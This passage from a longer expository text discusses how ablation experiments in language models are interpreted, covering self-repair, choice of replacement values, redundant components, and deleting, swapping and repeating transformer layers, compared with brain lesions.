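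Some of the repair did not involve other heads or neurons at all. Before the model computes its scores, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then in the simplest case, with no later components to respond,

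change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor has made up for more than half of the loss, although no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as only a rough indication.

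### Whether anything takes over

A model could show "self-repair" in measurements without having a backup that turns on when a component is removed, although the name suggests one. Suppose that an early component adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and a later one, in response, subtracts 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If we ablate the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. We would record the difference of 0.7 as self-repair.

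Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each whether factual statements were true, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' activity instead of simply deleting them, moving it in steps from its value for a true statement to its value for a matching false one, or the reverse. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much various later neurons and directions each supported the original verdict.

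A true reserve should stay quiet until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. Most of the later units instead followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

If own is 0 and γ is −1, the unit opposes the verdict by 1 in the intact model and has no effect at the midpoint. An ordinary ablation would make the unit appear to compensate for the removed part. Of the 81 units that the altered neurons could influence, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 a reliably positive one. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the task about names fitted the line, and all seven had a negative γ.

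The 81 units were chosen because their outputs raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may be different in the rest of the network. The straight line also holds only within the range of values that occur naturally. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, produced 0.97 logits of repair. Heads known to suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, while 0.51 came from the remaining heads and MLP blocks. Some of those may be unidentified counterweights, or they may be real substitutes, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

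Later components do correct earlier ones in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each transformer layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer tended to add to that contribution instead of opposing it. They did not find regular corrections in GPT-2, where researchers first saw self-repair, so this pattern cannot fully explain self-repair.

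On either account, self-repair differs from a patient's recovery from a stroke. Recovery takes weeks or months, during which the surviving tissue changes its connections and the patient practises. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without any change to the weights. The model has not learned to cope with the damage, so it would respond the same way each time the ablation was repeated.

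### States that training never produced

Ablation can also give later components combinations of activations that no text would produce. Those components were trained only on ordinary activations, so nothing in training made them respond sensibly to anything else. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* similarly warns that adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that does not occur naturally.

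Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance. Deletion removes information that later components would have used, while spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model process its text as if it were a different text or conflict with the outputs of other components. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model depended on the part. If a resample ablation puts a head's output for a sentence about Alice and Tom into the sentence about Mary and John, the model loses information favoring "Mary" and may gain false information favoring "Alice".

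The three usual replacements carry this risk to different degrees. Zero may be far from any value the part normally takes. The mean is in the middle of the normal values, but a part that switches between strongly positive and strongly negative values never produces it. A resampled output is a value the part does produce, but on a different text. The choice also affects the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model mattered most. The normalisation's divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on about 99% under mean ablation and on about 91% under resample ablation.

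Li and Janson propose a fourth replacement, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on the chosen task. They find this constant by training. It is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any particular one, and the deletion is as complete as under the other methods. Any additional damage from zero ablation must therefore come from spoofing. They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John.

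| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ablation (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation did not come from losing the component's information. The right-hand column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which disturbs the model less because it changes only the decisive words of a sentence. Zero ablation ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

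Optimal ablation has a weakness too, because it cannot detect an output that is the same for every text. Suppose a head adds the same vector, meaning "a name comes next", to every sentence in the task. The best constant to replace the head's output is that vector, so the measured importance is zero, although the model may need the vector. Mean ablation over the same sentences misses the head for the same reason, but zero ablation would reveal it. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to measure everything a part supplies or only what varies between texts.

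The difference matters even more when an experimenter removes many units together. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the value coordinates in the attention heads of several models. These coordinates fail the test of notation, but they are adequate for comparing replacements. The language model Mistral 7B ranked the correct next token first 60% of the time when intact. This fell to 48% when the coordinates were replaced with zeros, 50% with means and 51% with each coordinate's most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values taken from random or generated text. The order varied between models, and in an image model the first three replacements were about equally good. For related reasons, researchers disagree about zero ablation of units that respond selectively to language.

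No replacement fully removes the problem, but unnatural activations cannot explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also reports repair in a Pythia model when the weights of certain heads were only rounded to a coarse 4-bit scale, which leaves the heads working, though less accurately.

### When two parts can do the same job

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and either is enough for a task. If we ablate only one, the other is still enough and the score stays at 1. If we ablate both, the score falls to 0. An experimenter who removes one component at a time concludes that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them to do the task.

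The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, gives a fairer result. We start with both A and B missing, restore them one at a time, and credit each with the improvement it brings. Whichever we restore first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. We then average each component's credit over the two possible orders, which gives each one half.

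But the Shapley value doesn't show how A and B combine to produce the score. The table compares this network with one that needs both components and one in which each supplies half of the score. The last column is the loss from ablating both components minus the sum of the losses from ablating each alone.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
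|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Each does half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

All three arrangements give the same Shapley values. To tell them apart, we need the results of the separate and joint ablations themselves.

Real networks contain cases close to the first row. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating the three main heads changed this margin by only 0.28. When they also ablated the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

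Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can be guaranteed to find a backup, because a completely dormant one may look exactly like a component that does nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and look for candidates that matter more the second time. If we pick one of the eight backup heads and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they first removed three other heads instead of the main ones, chosen to cause similar damage at similar depth, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

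Few parts of a complex system are strictly necessary or sufficient for a task. Suppose that component A can do a task only with the help of component C, while component B can do it alone. A and C together are then sufficient but not necessary, and A is a necessary part of that pair. *Lost in translation* calls such a factor by its name in philosophy, an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is unnecessary but sufficient. It argues that in complex systems, including brains, we need to describe a whole field of such factors. "X does T" is then the wrong form of answer, because X contributes to T only in combination with certain other parts.

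Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested how well single lesions identify what each part contributes when the experimenter can check the answer. They took a small artificial network that played a classic arcade game and lesioned all of its units and connections, first one at a time and then in combinations. The single lesions gave a biased picture and missed contributions that the combined lesions revealed. Inference from a few patients with different injuries is unlikely to be safer, since lesion inference went wrong even in a small network where nothing else varied between experiments.

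### The cost of trying combinations

Removing several parts at once solves the problem of redundancy in principle, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, which researchers could test with enough effort. They form more than 10⁴³ groups of all sizes. An exact Shapley value depends on the score of every group, so researchers estimate it from a random sample of the orders in which the heads can be removed.

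A better search method may not get around this. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce a network's output is NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). It stays NP-hard even if the set only has to give the right output for a single input. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a feasible time.

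Adolfi and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem, deciding whether some k people in a group all know one another, into a network. The network has a neuron for every person, a neuron for every pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a certain small set of neurons is sufficient exactly when k such people exist. For three mutual acquaintances, the set has eight neurons: three for the people, three for the pairs and the two extra ones. A method that always found the smallest sufficient set quickly would therefore also solve the acquaintance problem quickly. They report that even approximate answers are infeasible in general.

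These results concern the worst case, and training may produce networks that are easier to search than ones built for a proof. Components also tend to vary widely in importance. Rushing and Nanda point out that when a few components matter far more than the rest, a researcher can often identify them even if self-repair hides part of their effect. But she can't assume that the circuit she found is the only one or the smallest.

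### What full access adds

A network is still a far better subject for these experiments than a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists the advantages. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise or fatigue. He knows the strength of every connection, which even a complete map of a brain's wiring would not show. He can silence a neuron, force it to a chosen value or rewrite part of the network. His colleagues elsewhere can study the same neurons in the same network. They all know, for instance, that neuron 447 in one layer of the image model InceptionV1 detects cars.

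An experimenter who removes part of a network knows exactly what she removed, can undo the removal, and can repeat the test on a million texts. She can measure what the other parts do instead of assuming that they carry on as before, or hold them at their original values to isolate the direct effect. If she suspects that one part compensates for another, she can remove both together. A neurologist can do very little of this, because no two strokes destroy the same tissue, patients differ before their injuries as well as after, and nobody can put the tissue back to check.

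Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages. Their simulation gave them every connection and the state of every transistor, and they could remove any transistor and put it back. Their lesion results still suggested that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, because they used whole games as tests, and each game depends on many operations. Complete access is also not enough to work out what a part does from a list of failures, or to determine whether a transistor, or an attention head, was the right unit to remove.

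Recording more activity will not fill these gaps by itself. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) indicates that a unit's activity may not match its contribution, which depends on what later units do with its signal. A researcher who thinks that a head copies names has to state what the head reads and writes, then predict the results on new texts and under interventions she has not yet tried. For instance, if she swaps the two names in the sentence, the head's output should now favour "John". An ablation can refute or support such a hypothesis, but the hypothesis has to come from somewhere else.

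## Transformer layers as parts: what deleting, swapping and repeating them shows

When researchers delete a layer from the middle of a transformer, or swap it with its neighbour, the model usually still predicts most tokens as before. This suggests that these layers don't divide their work like stations on an assembly line, each doing one job. Removing a station would leave a particular flaw in the product, and reordering the stations would cause trouble.

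### Many paths through one stack

The usual explanation comes from work on older image-recognition networks. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) recount in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that Andreas Veit and colleagues deleted and reordered the layers of residual networks, which have the same kind of running sum as a transformer, and called these experiments "lesion" studies. Veit and colleagues argued that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of many shallower networks that each contribute to the answer.

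Two layers are enough to show where the shallower networks come from. If g₁ and g₂ are the updates that the two layers add, the output is

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

If g₂ were linear, its response to a sum would equal the sum of its responses, and we could write the output as

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x) + g₂(g₁(x))

Each of the four terms is a path from input to output. One path skips both layers, two go through one layer each, and one goes through both. A stack of n layers has 2ⁿ paths, so GPT-2 small, with 12 transformer layers, has 4,096. Only one goes through all 12, while 924 go through exactly six. Deleting a layer removes the 2,048 paths that use it and leaves the other 2,048 unchanged.

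Real layers are not linear, so the expansion is only approximate. The paths also contribute unequally, so we cannot work out the damage by counting them. A more direct way is to look at the residual stream. When we delete layer k, the change in the final vector is the loss of g_k plus the response of the later layers:

change = −g_k + Σ (new update of layer m − old update of layer m), summed over all m > k

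Deleting a layer has little effect if both terms are small. Suppose the residual stream has length 50 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. Skipping the layer changes the stream's direction by less than six degrees. The next component normalises its input, so it depends mainly on the stream's direction and receives nearly the same input as before. The second term can also partly cancel the first, as happens in self-repair.

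### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. In one experiment they deleted each layer in turn, and in another they ran each pair of neighbouring layers in reverse order. They did not retrain the models afterwards, and ran them on a million tokens of text similar to their training data.

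They report that the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, measured as the share of tokens for which the top prediction stayed the same. Models with more layers were more robust, partly as expected, because one layer is a twelfth of the stack in GPT-2 small but a forty-eighth in GPT-2 XL. Even at 95%, the top prediction changes at one position in twenty.

Removing the first transformer layer severely damaged the models' predictions, spreading their probability over a great many tokens rather than fixing it on one. Lad and colleagues think this layer works more like an extension of the table of token vectors than an ordinary layer. In the Pythia models, the attention block and the MLP block of each layer run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP block depends only on the current token. Without the first layer, the later layers receive vectors of a kind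 they never received in training. The last layer also matters, but less consistently. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but most of GPT-2's predictions stayed the same.

Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning their order makes little difference. The GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models, but the reason is unclear. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which may have increased redundancy, and GPT-2's layers contain fewer weights, so each deletion removes less.

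### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages, based on these experiments and several other measurements, some of which included Microsoft's Phi models. One of their tools, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence other than deletion |
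|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, many neurons raise the scores of particular tokens |
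| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that are no longer needed | In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them |

Deleting layers separates only the two ends of the stack from the middle. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies within the middle, where deleting a layer does little damage, so it depends entirely on the other measurements. To support the idea of an ensemble, Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the next token was "ing" from the activity of neurons that raise or lower token scores. Probes that used several neurons did better than any single-neuron probe. But a probe usually improves when it has more inputs, so the result does not show that the model itself adds up the neurons' contributions in this way.

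Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, and a particular kind of token may follow a different pattern. Averages can also hide specialisation: if a layer were essential for one token in a hundred and useless for the rest, deleting it would change 1% of the predictions, and the layer would look almost redundant.

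Each proposed stage, except perhaps the last, spans several transformer layers. If the stages are real, the natural candidate for a functional part is a block of consecutive layers rather than a single layer.

### Replacing, interchanging and deleting

Garcia shows that different tests of whether layers do much the same thing can give different results, so the middle layers' tolerance of both deletion and swapping doesn't establish that they all do. In a replacement, the experimenter overwrites one layer with a copy of another, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten one doesn't run at all. In an interchange, two layers trade places and both still run. In a deletion, the experimenter removes one layer.

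Suppose the residual stream is a single number, layer A always adds 3, and layer B always adds 4. An input of 10 becomes 17, whichever layer comes first. Replacing A with a copy of B gives 18, and deleting A gives 14. The order of the two layers therefore doesn't matter, but neither can substitute for the other and neither is redundant.

Garcia measures the effect of a replacement or interchange by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

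KL = Σ p(token) · ln(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the intact model's distribution and q is the altered model's. If the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 and all other tokens together 0.3, and the altered model gives 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.18. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the most similar pair under replacement was layers 4 and 5, counting from 0, with a divergence of 0.036. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2.

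He measures the effect of deletions with perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The next table shows which layers of Qwen3-8B each criterion selects for deletion and how much deleting them raises perplexity from the original 12.09. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar the activations at two layers are, and Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the vectors passing through it.

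| Criterion | Layer chosen first | Increase in perplexity, one layer | Increase, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 17 | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Block Influence | 17 | 2.5% | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 10 | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| CKA | 7 | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Replacement | 32 | 11.2% | 48.1% |

Deleting the layer that CKA selects does more damage than deleting a randomly chosen one. Similar activations are therefore a poor guide to whether a layer is expendable, since later layers can depend on a small change that the layer makes to the vector. But Block Influence is also computed only from activations, and it selects the same layer first as the interchange test. The effect of deletion can also differ greatly between neighbouring layers. Deleting layer 7 raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9%.

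The advantage of interchange also depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange selects layer 25 and replacement selects layer 11, and deleting either raises perplexity by 9.2%. The two criteria are still nearly tied when five layers are deleted. Block Influence selects layer 2, and deleting it raises perplexity by 24.1%, more than deleting a randomly chosen layer did.

Two layers that can trade places may still depend on each other. If they were identical, for example, swapping them would have no effect, however strongly each responded to the other. Garcia's argument that swappable layers make roughly independent contributions therefore does not hold in every case. Deleting several layers together gives more direct evidence of whether their contributions are independent. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 0.98 and deleting layer 15 raised it by 1.04. Deleting both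 raised it by 2.26, which is 0.24 more than the sum. The two contributions are nearly additive, but each layer matters slightly more when the other is missing.

### Redundant for what?

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for calling a layer redundant, using the same models for both. Engineers delete layers to make models cheaper to run, and they commonly treat redundancy as a fixed property of the trained network. Kim and colleagues removed seven or nine layers from each of three models with 8 billion weights. Under the first criterion, they looked for the layers whose removal least affected the prediction of ordinary web text. Under the second, they used commonsense questions and looked for the layers whose removal least reduced the model's preference for the right answers.

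With web text, the search mostly selected a run of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the stack. With commonsense questions, it selected layers scattered more widely. The resulting models were very different. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B without nine of its layers, which Kim and colleagues chose by deleting each layer once and ranking the results:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average perplexity on three text collections | Average accuracy on six question sets |
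|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.64 | 74.1% |
| Nine layers removed, chosen on web text | 32.42 | 54.7% |
| Nine layers removed, chosen on commonsense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The third model can hardly predict text, yet it answers the questions almost as well as the second. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the two sets of layers were about equally expendable.

Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy is a property of a model, a measure and a dataset taken together, which agrees with Cummins's view that a function is always relative to a capacity. But Kim and colleagues changed the measure and the data at the same time, so their design cannot separate the effects of the two. They also ran each search with only one random seed. Changing the search method altered accuracy on the questions by up to 7.5 points, compared with up to 5.8 points for changing the set-up.

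### Layers that matter for mathematics

If redundancy depends on the task, some layers may be much more important for one task than for others. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report the clearest candidates in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They deleted one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

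Nepal and colleagues found that mathematical accuracy fell sharply when they deleted layer 23 of Qwen or layer 15 or 18 of Llama. They report losses of 60 to 80% from deleting such critical layers. On TriviaQA, they found no critical layer and report a maximum loss of 10 to 30%. That range presumably excludes the earliest layers, since the models could not produce coherent text without them.

Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the answers of a stronger model, and one trained with reinforcement learning. The same layers were critical in nearly all of them, for both easy and hard problems, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

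The function of these layers is less clear. Nepal and colleagues print an answer from each damaged model to a question about how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also planned the solution correctly, but computed 20/8 as 4. Both models reasoned correctly and made arithmetic errors. Two answers are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that "mathematical reasoning" may be too broad a name for what the models lost.

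The length of the answers may also exaggerate the difference between the tasks. If a deletion changes one token in twenty at random, an answer of 20 tokens has about a 36% chance of staying unchanged, while one of 200 tokens has almost none. Many changes would be harmless, but a worked solution has more places where an error can spoil the result than a short factual answer does. Length could explain why deleting layer 23 appears to have a mild effect on TriviaQA, but not why that layer matters so much more than most of its neighbours. The evidence for specialisation would be stronger if deleting some other layer spoiled factual answers and spared mathematics, but Nepal and colleagues report no such layer.

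They also deleted the attention block and the MLP block of each layer separately. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, deleting either block raised the loss. In layer 18 of Llama, deleting the MLP block alone did about as much damage as deleting the whole layer, and deleting the attention block did very little, so the MLP block is probably the best place to start looking for a functional part in that layer.

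### Repeating layers

An experimenter can also run a layer twice instead of removing it. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) searched for repetitions that improve Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, without any training. For each of the 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers, he ran the model to the end of the block, sent the result back to the beginning of the block, and continued from there through the last layer.

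Ng scored each version on 16 arithmetic questions, such as large cube roots that the model had to estimate without showing any working, and on social scenes in which it had to rate people's emotions. The best version ran layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied this change to a fine-tuned copy of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard, where it took first place in 2024. The change raised the copy's average score by 2.61%. Scores rose on five of the six tests, including by 17.72% on multi-step reasoning, and fell by 2.05% on following instructions. Ng had not used any of the six tests in his search.

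Ng also reports that repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse. He infers that the seven layers work like the steps of a recipe, so repeating them helps only when all seven are repeated together. In another model, GLM-4.7, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block was long enough, and the benefit disappeared when the block extended a few layers further. Ng concludes that training produces indivisible circuits of several layers with definite boundaries.

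Ng's own later results weaken that conclusion. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, published the same month, he searched Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, and rescored the best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenes. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by a total of 0.112. Repeating the eight layers from 26 to 33 raised them by 0.129. Repeating one layer thus gave 87% of the improvement from repeating eight, which is hard to reconcile with an indivisible circuit. Ng still reads the results as support for circuits, arguing that the essential one is small.

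When a search tries thousands of versions on a few questions, the best score is likely to be partly luck. In the original search, which used 16 questions of each type, the best single block improved the total by 0.210. On the larger test sets, that block was not among the four best trade-offs between size and score, the highest of which reached only 0.129.

The same caution applies to a replication on the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* reports scores for 667 versions of it. Repeating layer 21 once improved the combined score by 11.9%, and 14 of the 35 single-layer repetitions beat the intact model. But all the versions, including the best ones, were scored on the same 32 questions. If repetition made no real difference, random variation would put about half of the 35 above the intact model. Ng's posts and the replication are self-published and have not been peer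 reviewed.

These experiments give better evidence about the format of the residual stream than about circuits. Ng's model repeated layers 45 to 51, so layer 45 received the output of layer 51, which never happened in training. The model still worked, so these layers must use fairly similar representations. Repeating layers near either end of the stack was usually harmful, which fits the results of deleting the first and last layers.

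### Transformer layers and blocks under the four tests

Almost any transformer layer passes the test of causal contribution. Even the least harmful deletion in Garcia's experiments on Qwen3-8B changed the model's predictions, and deleting the first layer ruins a model. Deleting a middle layer does less damage, but how much less depends on how the damage is measured.

Selectivity is much rarer. Neither the first layer nor the table of token vectors is selective, and most middle layers show no strong preference for any task researchers have tried. The layers Nepal and colleagues identified are the best candidates, but the evidence for their selectivity comes from comparing long worked answers with short factual ones.

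The evidence on separability is weaker still. Deleting or swapping whole layers does not measure how strongly a layer's attention block and MLP block are connected. The result for layer 18 of Llama suggests that the two blocks of a layer need not work as a unit. Patrawala and colleagues observed corrections between neighbouring layers, which suggests that some strong connections cross layer boundaries.

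Whether the layer passes the test of notation depends on the architecture. Where attention and MLP blocks alternate, as in GPT-2, its boundaries are partly a matter of choice. The Pythia models are different. The two blocks of a Pythia layer read the same vector and add their outputs to it together:

x″ = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x)

Here the computation itself pairs the blocks, which makes the layer's boundaries less arbitrary but does not mean the two blocks share a task.

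Blocks of several layers qualify as parts somewhat better than single layers do, especially at the beginning of the stack, where deletion, repetition and attention patterns all indicate that the layers do distinctive work. Ng also compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of four sentences: a factual statement and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, translations of the same sentence resembled each other more than different sentences in the same language did, while near both ends of the stack, language mattered more than content. Four sentences are a very small sample, but the result is consistent with separate early, middle and late stages.

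The boundaries within the middle layers are much less certain. The best block to repeat for arithmetic was often not the best for judging emotions, and Kim and colleagues found that which layers were expendable depended on the set-up. A researcher who believes that layers 45 to 51 of a model form one part could fix those boundaries in advance and test them on new questions. If the belief is right, repeating that block should give better results than repeating a shorter block inside it or a block of the same length that starts one layer earlier or later.

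## Why removing a transformer layer is compared with removing one cortical layer everywhere

Deleting a transformer layer may look like the natural way to give a language model a brain lesion. But a lesion destroys tissue in one place, while a transformer layer works at every token position. One might therefore guess that deleting it has more in common with removing a single cortical layer from all cortical columns than with destroying one brain region. The guess comes from the layout of the two systems, not from an experiment. The reasoning behind it goes like this:

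1. A transformer layer applies the same weights at every token position, so deleting it removes it from all of them.
2. Every text passes through every transformer layer, whatever the task.
3. Neurons that serve different kinds of task lie side by side within one transformer layer.
4. A brain region is a patch of cortex with its own inputs and outputs. A lesion there destroys all its cortical layers and leaves other patches in place.
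5. A cortical layer extends through many brain regions, so removing it everywhere would take something from each of them.
6. Deleting a transformer layer therefore cuts across tasks, as removing a cortical layer would, while a regional lesion cuts between them.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the architecture, but they do not show that a layer contributes to every task. A layer could process every text but add almost nothing to the residual stream unless the text contained numbers. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, an empirical claim, and researchers have found neurons serving different domains in the same transformer layers.

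Premise 4 is only roughly true, because a stroke can cut fibres that run beneath neighbouring regions or disrupt distant regions connected to the damaged one (diaschisis). One region may also serve several abilities. Still, some patients lose one ability and keep most of the others. H.M., for example, could still remember short lists of digits.

The premises are a reason to think that deleting a transformer layer is unlike a regional lesion, but they don't show that it is like removing a cortical layer. Many other kinds of damage would also impair many tasks, such as the loss of every tenth cell throughout the cortex, or a drug that weakened all its connections. The comparison with a cortical layer needs some further resemblance between the two.

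### Depth and position

The most obvious resemblance is that both removals clear one depth at every position. We can draw GPT-2 small's processing of the fourteen tokens in the sentence about the store as a grid 14 positions wide and 12 transformer layers deep. Deleting one layer clears 14 of the 168 squares, all in the same row. We can draw the cortex similarly, with places along the sheet as the width and about six cortical layers as the depth. Removing one cortical layer everywhere also clears a single row, whereas a regional lesion clears every row over a stretch of places.

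Although the drawings look alike, width represents token positions in the transformer and regions in the cortex. A patch of cortex that receives signals from the eyes keeps receiving them, but the tenth token position holds "John" in this sentence and might hold a comma or a number in the next. Nobody could therefore find a language or arithmetic region by searching along the positions. "Everywhere" means "at every word" in a transformer and "in every specialised region" in the cortex. Under Premise 3, the specialised neurons are inside the layer that runs at every word, which connects the two meanings.

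| In the transformer | In the cortex | Resemblance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | Cortical column | Many similar units side by side, each running through the full depth | Columns do not share weights, and their boundaries are disputed |
| Transformer layer | Cortical layer | One level of depth, present at every position | Cortical layers differ in cell type and wiring; transformer layers share one design |
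| Attention between positions | Connections along the cortical sheet | Information travels sideways | In a language model it travels only from earlier to later positions |
| Forward pass | Signal passing through a column | Each depth works on what others have produced | Transformer layers run once each, in series; loops join the cortical layers |

Cortical columns share a basic plan, but their connections can differ in strength. In *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, Douglas and Martin (2004) report the same basic arrangement of excitatory cells wherever anatomists have looked for it. According to Vernon Mountcastle's review *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), local circuits are basically similar within one region but may differ between regions in their cells, connections and way of processing. Removing layer 4 from the whole cortex would therefore take away a somewhat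 different circuit in each region, whereas deleting a transformer layer removes the same function at each position, applied to different vectors.

The cortex also has no first or last layer in the transformer's sense, because signals do not pass through its layers in order from top to bottom. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe a standard wiring diagram that researchers derived from recordings in the visual cortex of cats. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, enter at layer 4 and pass up to layers 2 and 3. Those two layers have two-way connections with layer 5, which sends signals to layer 6 and to targets below the cortex. (Anatomists write these layer numbers as Roman numerals, II to VI.)

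In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) consider the common analogy between network layers and cortical layers limited for similar reasons. But they point out that cells at different depths in one column can respond to surprisingly similar stimuli. In primary visual cortex, for instance, these cells may prefer edges of the same orientation. Removing one cortical layer would then leave other cells with the same preference above and below, while a regional lesion would remove them all. This gives the guess some support, since it suggests the content of a region could partly survive the loss of one of its layers.

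### Damage to cortical layers in patients

The closest human cases to losing one cortical layer everywhere occur when the brain runs short of oxygen or glucose. The cortex needs more energy than the white matter beneath it, and some cortical layers are more vulnerable than others. In cortical laminar necrosis, cells die in a band that follows the folds of the cortex. *Risk factors for poor prognosis in patients with cortical laminar necrosis* describes layers 3 to 5 as more susceptible, so even the typical case involves three layers instead of one.

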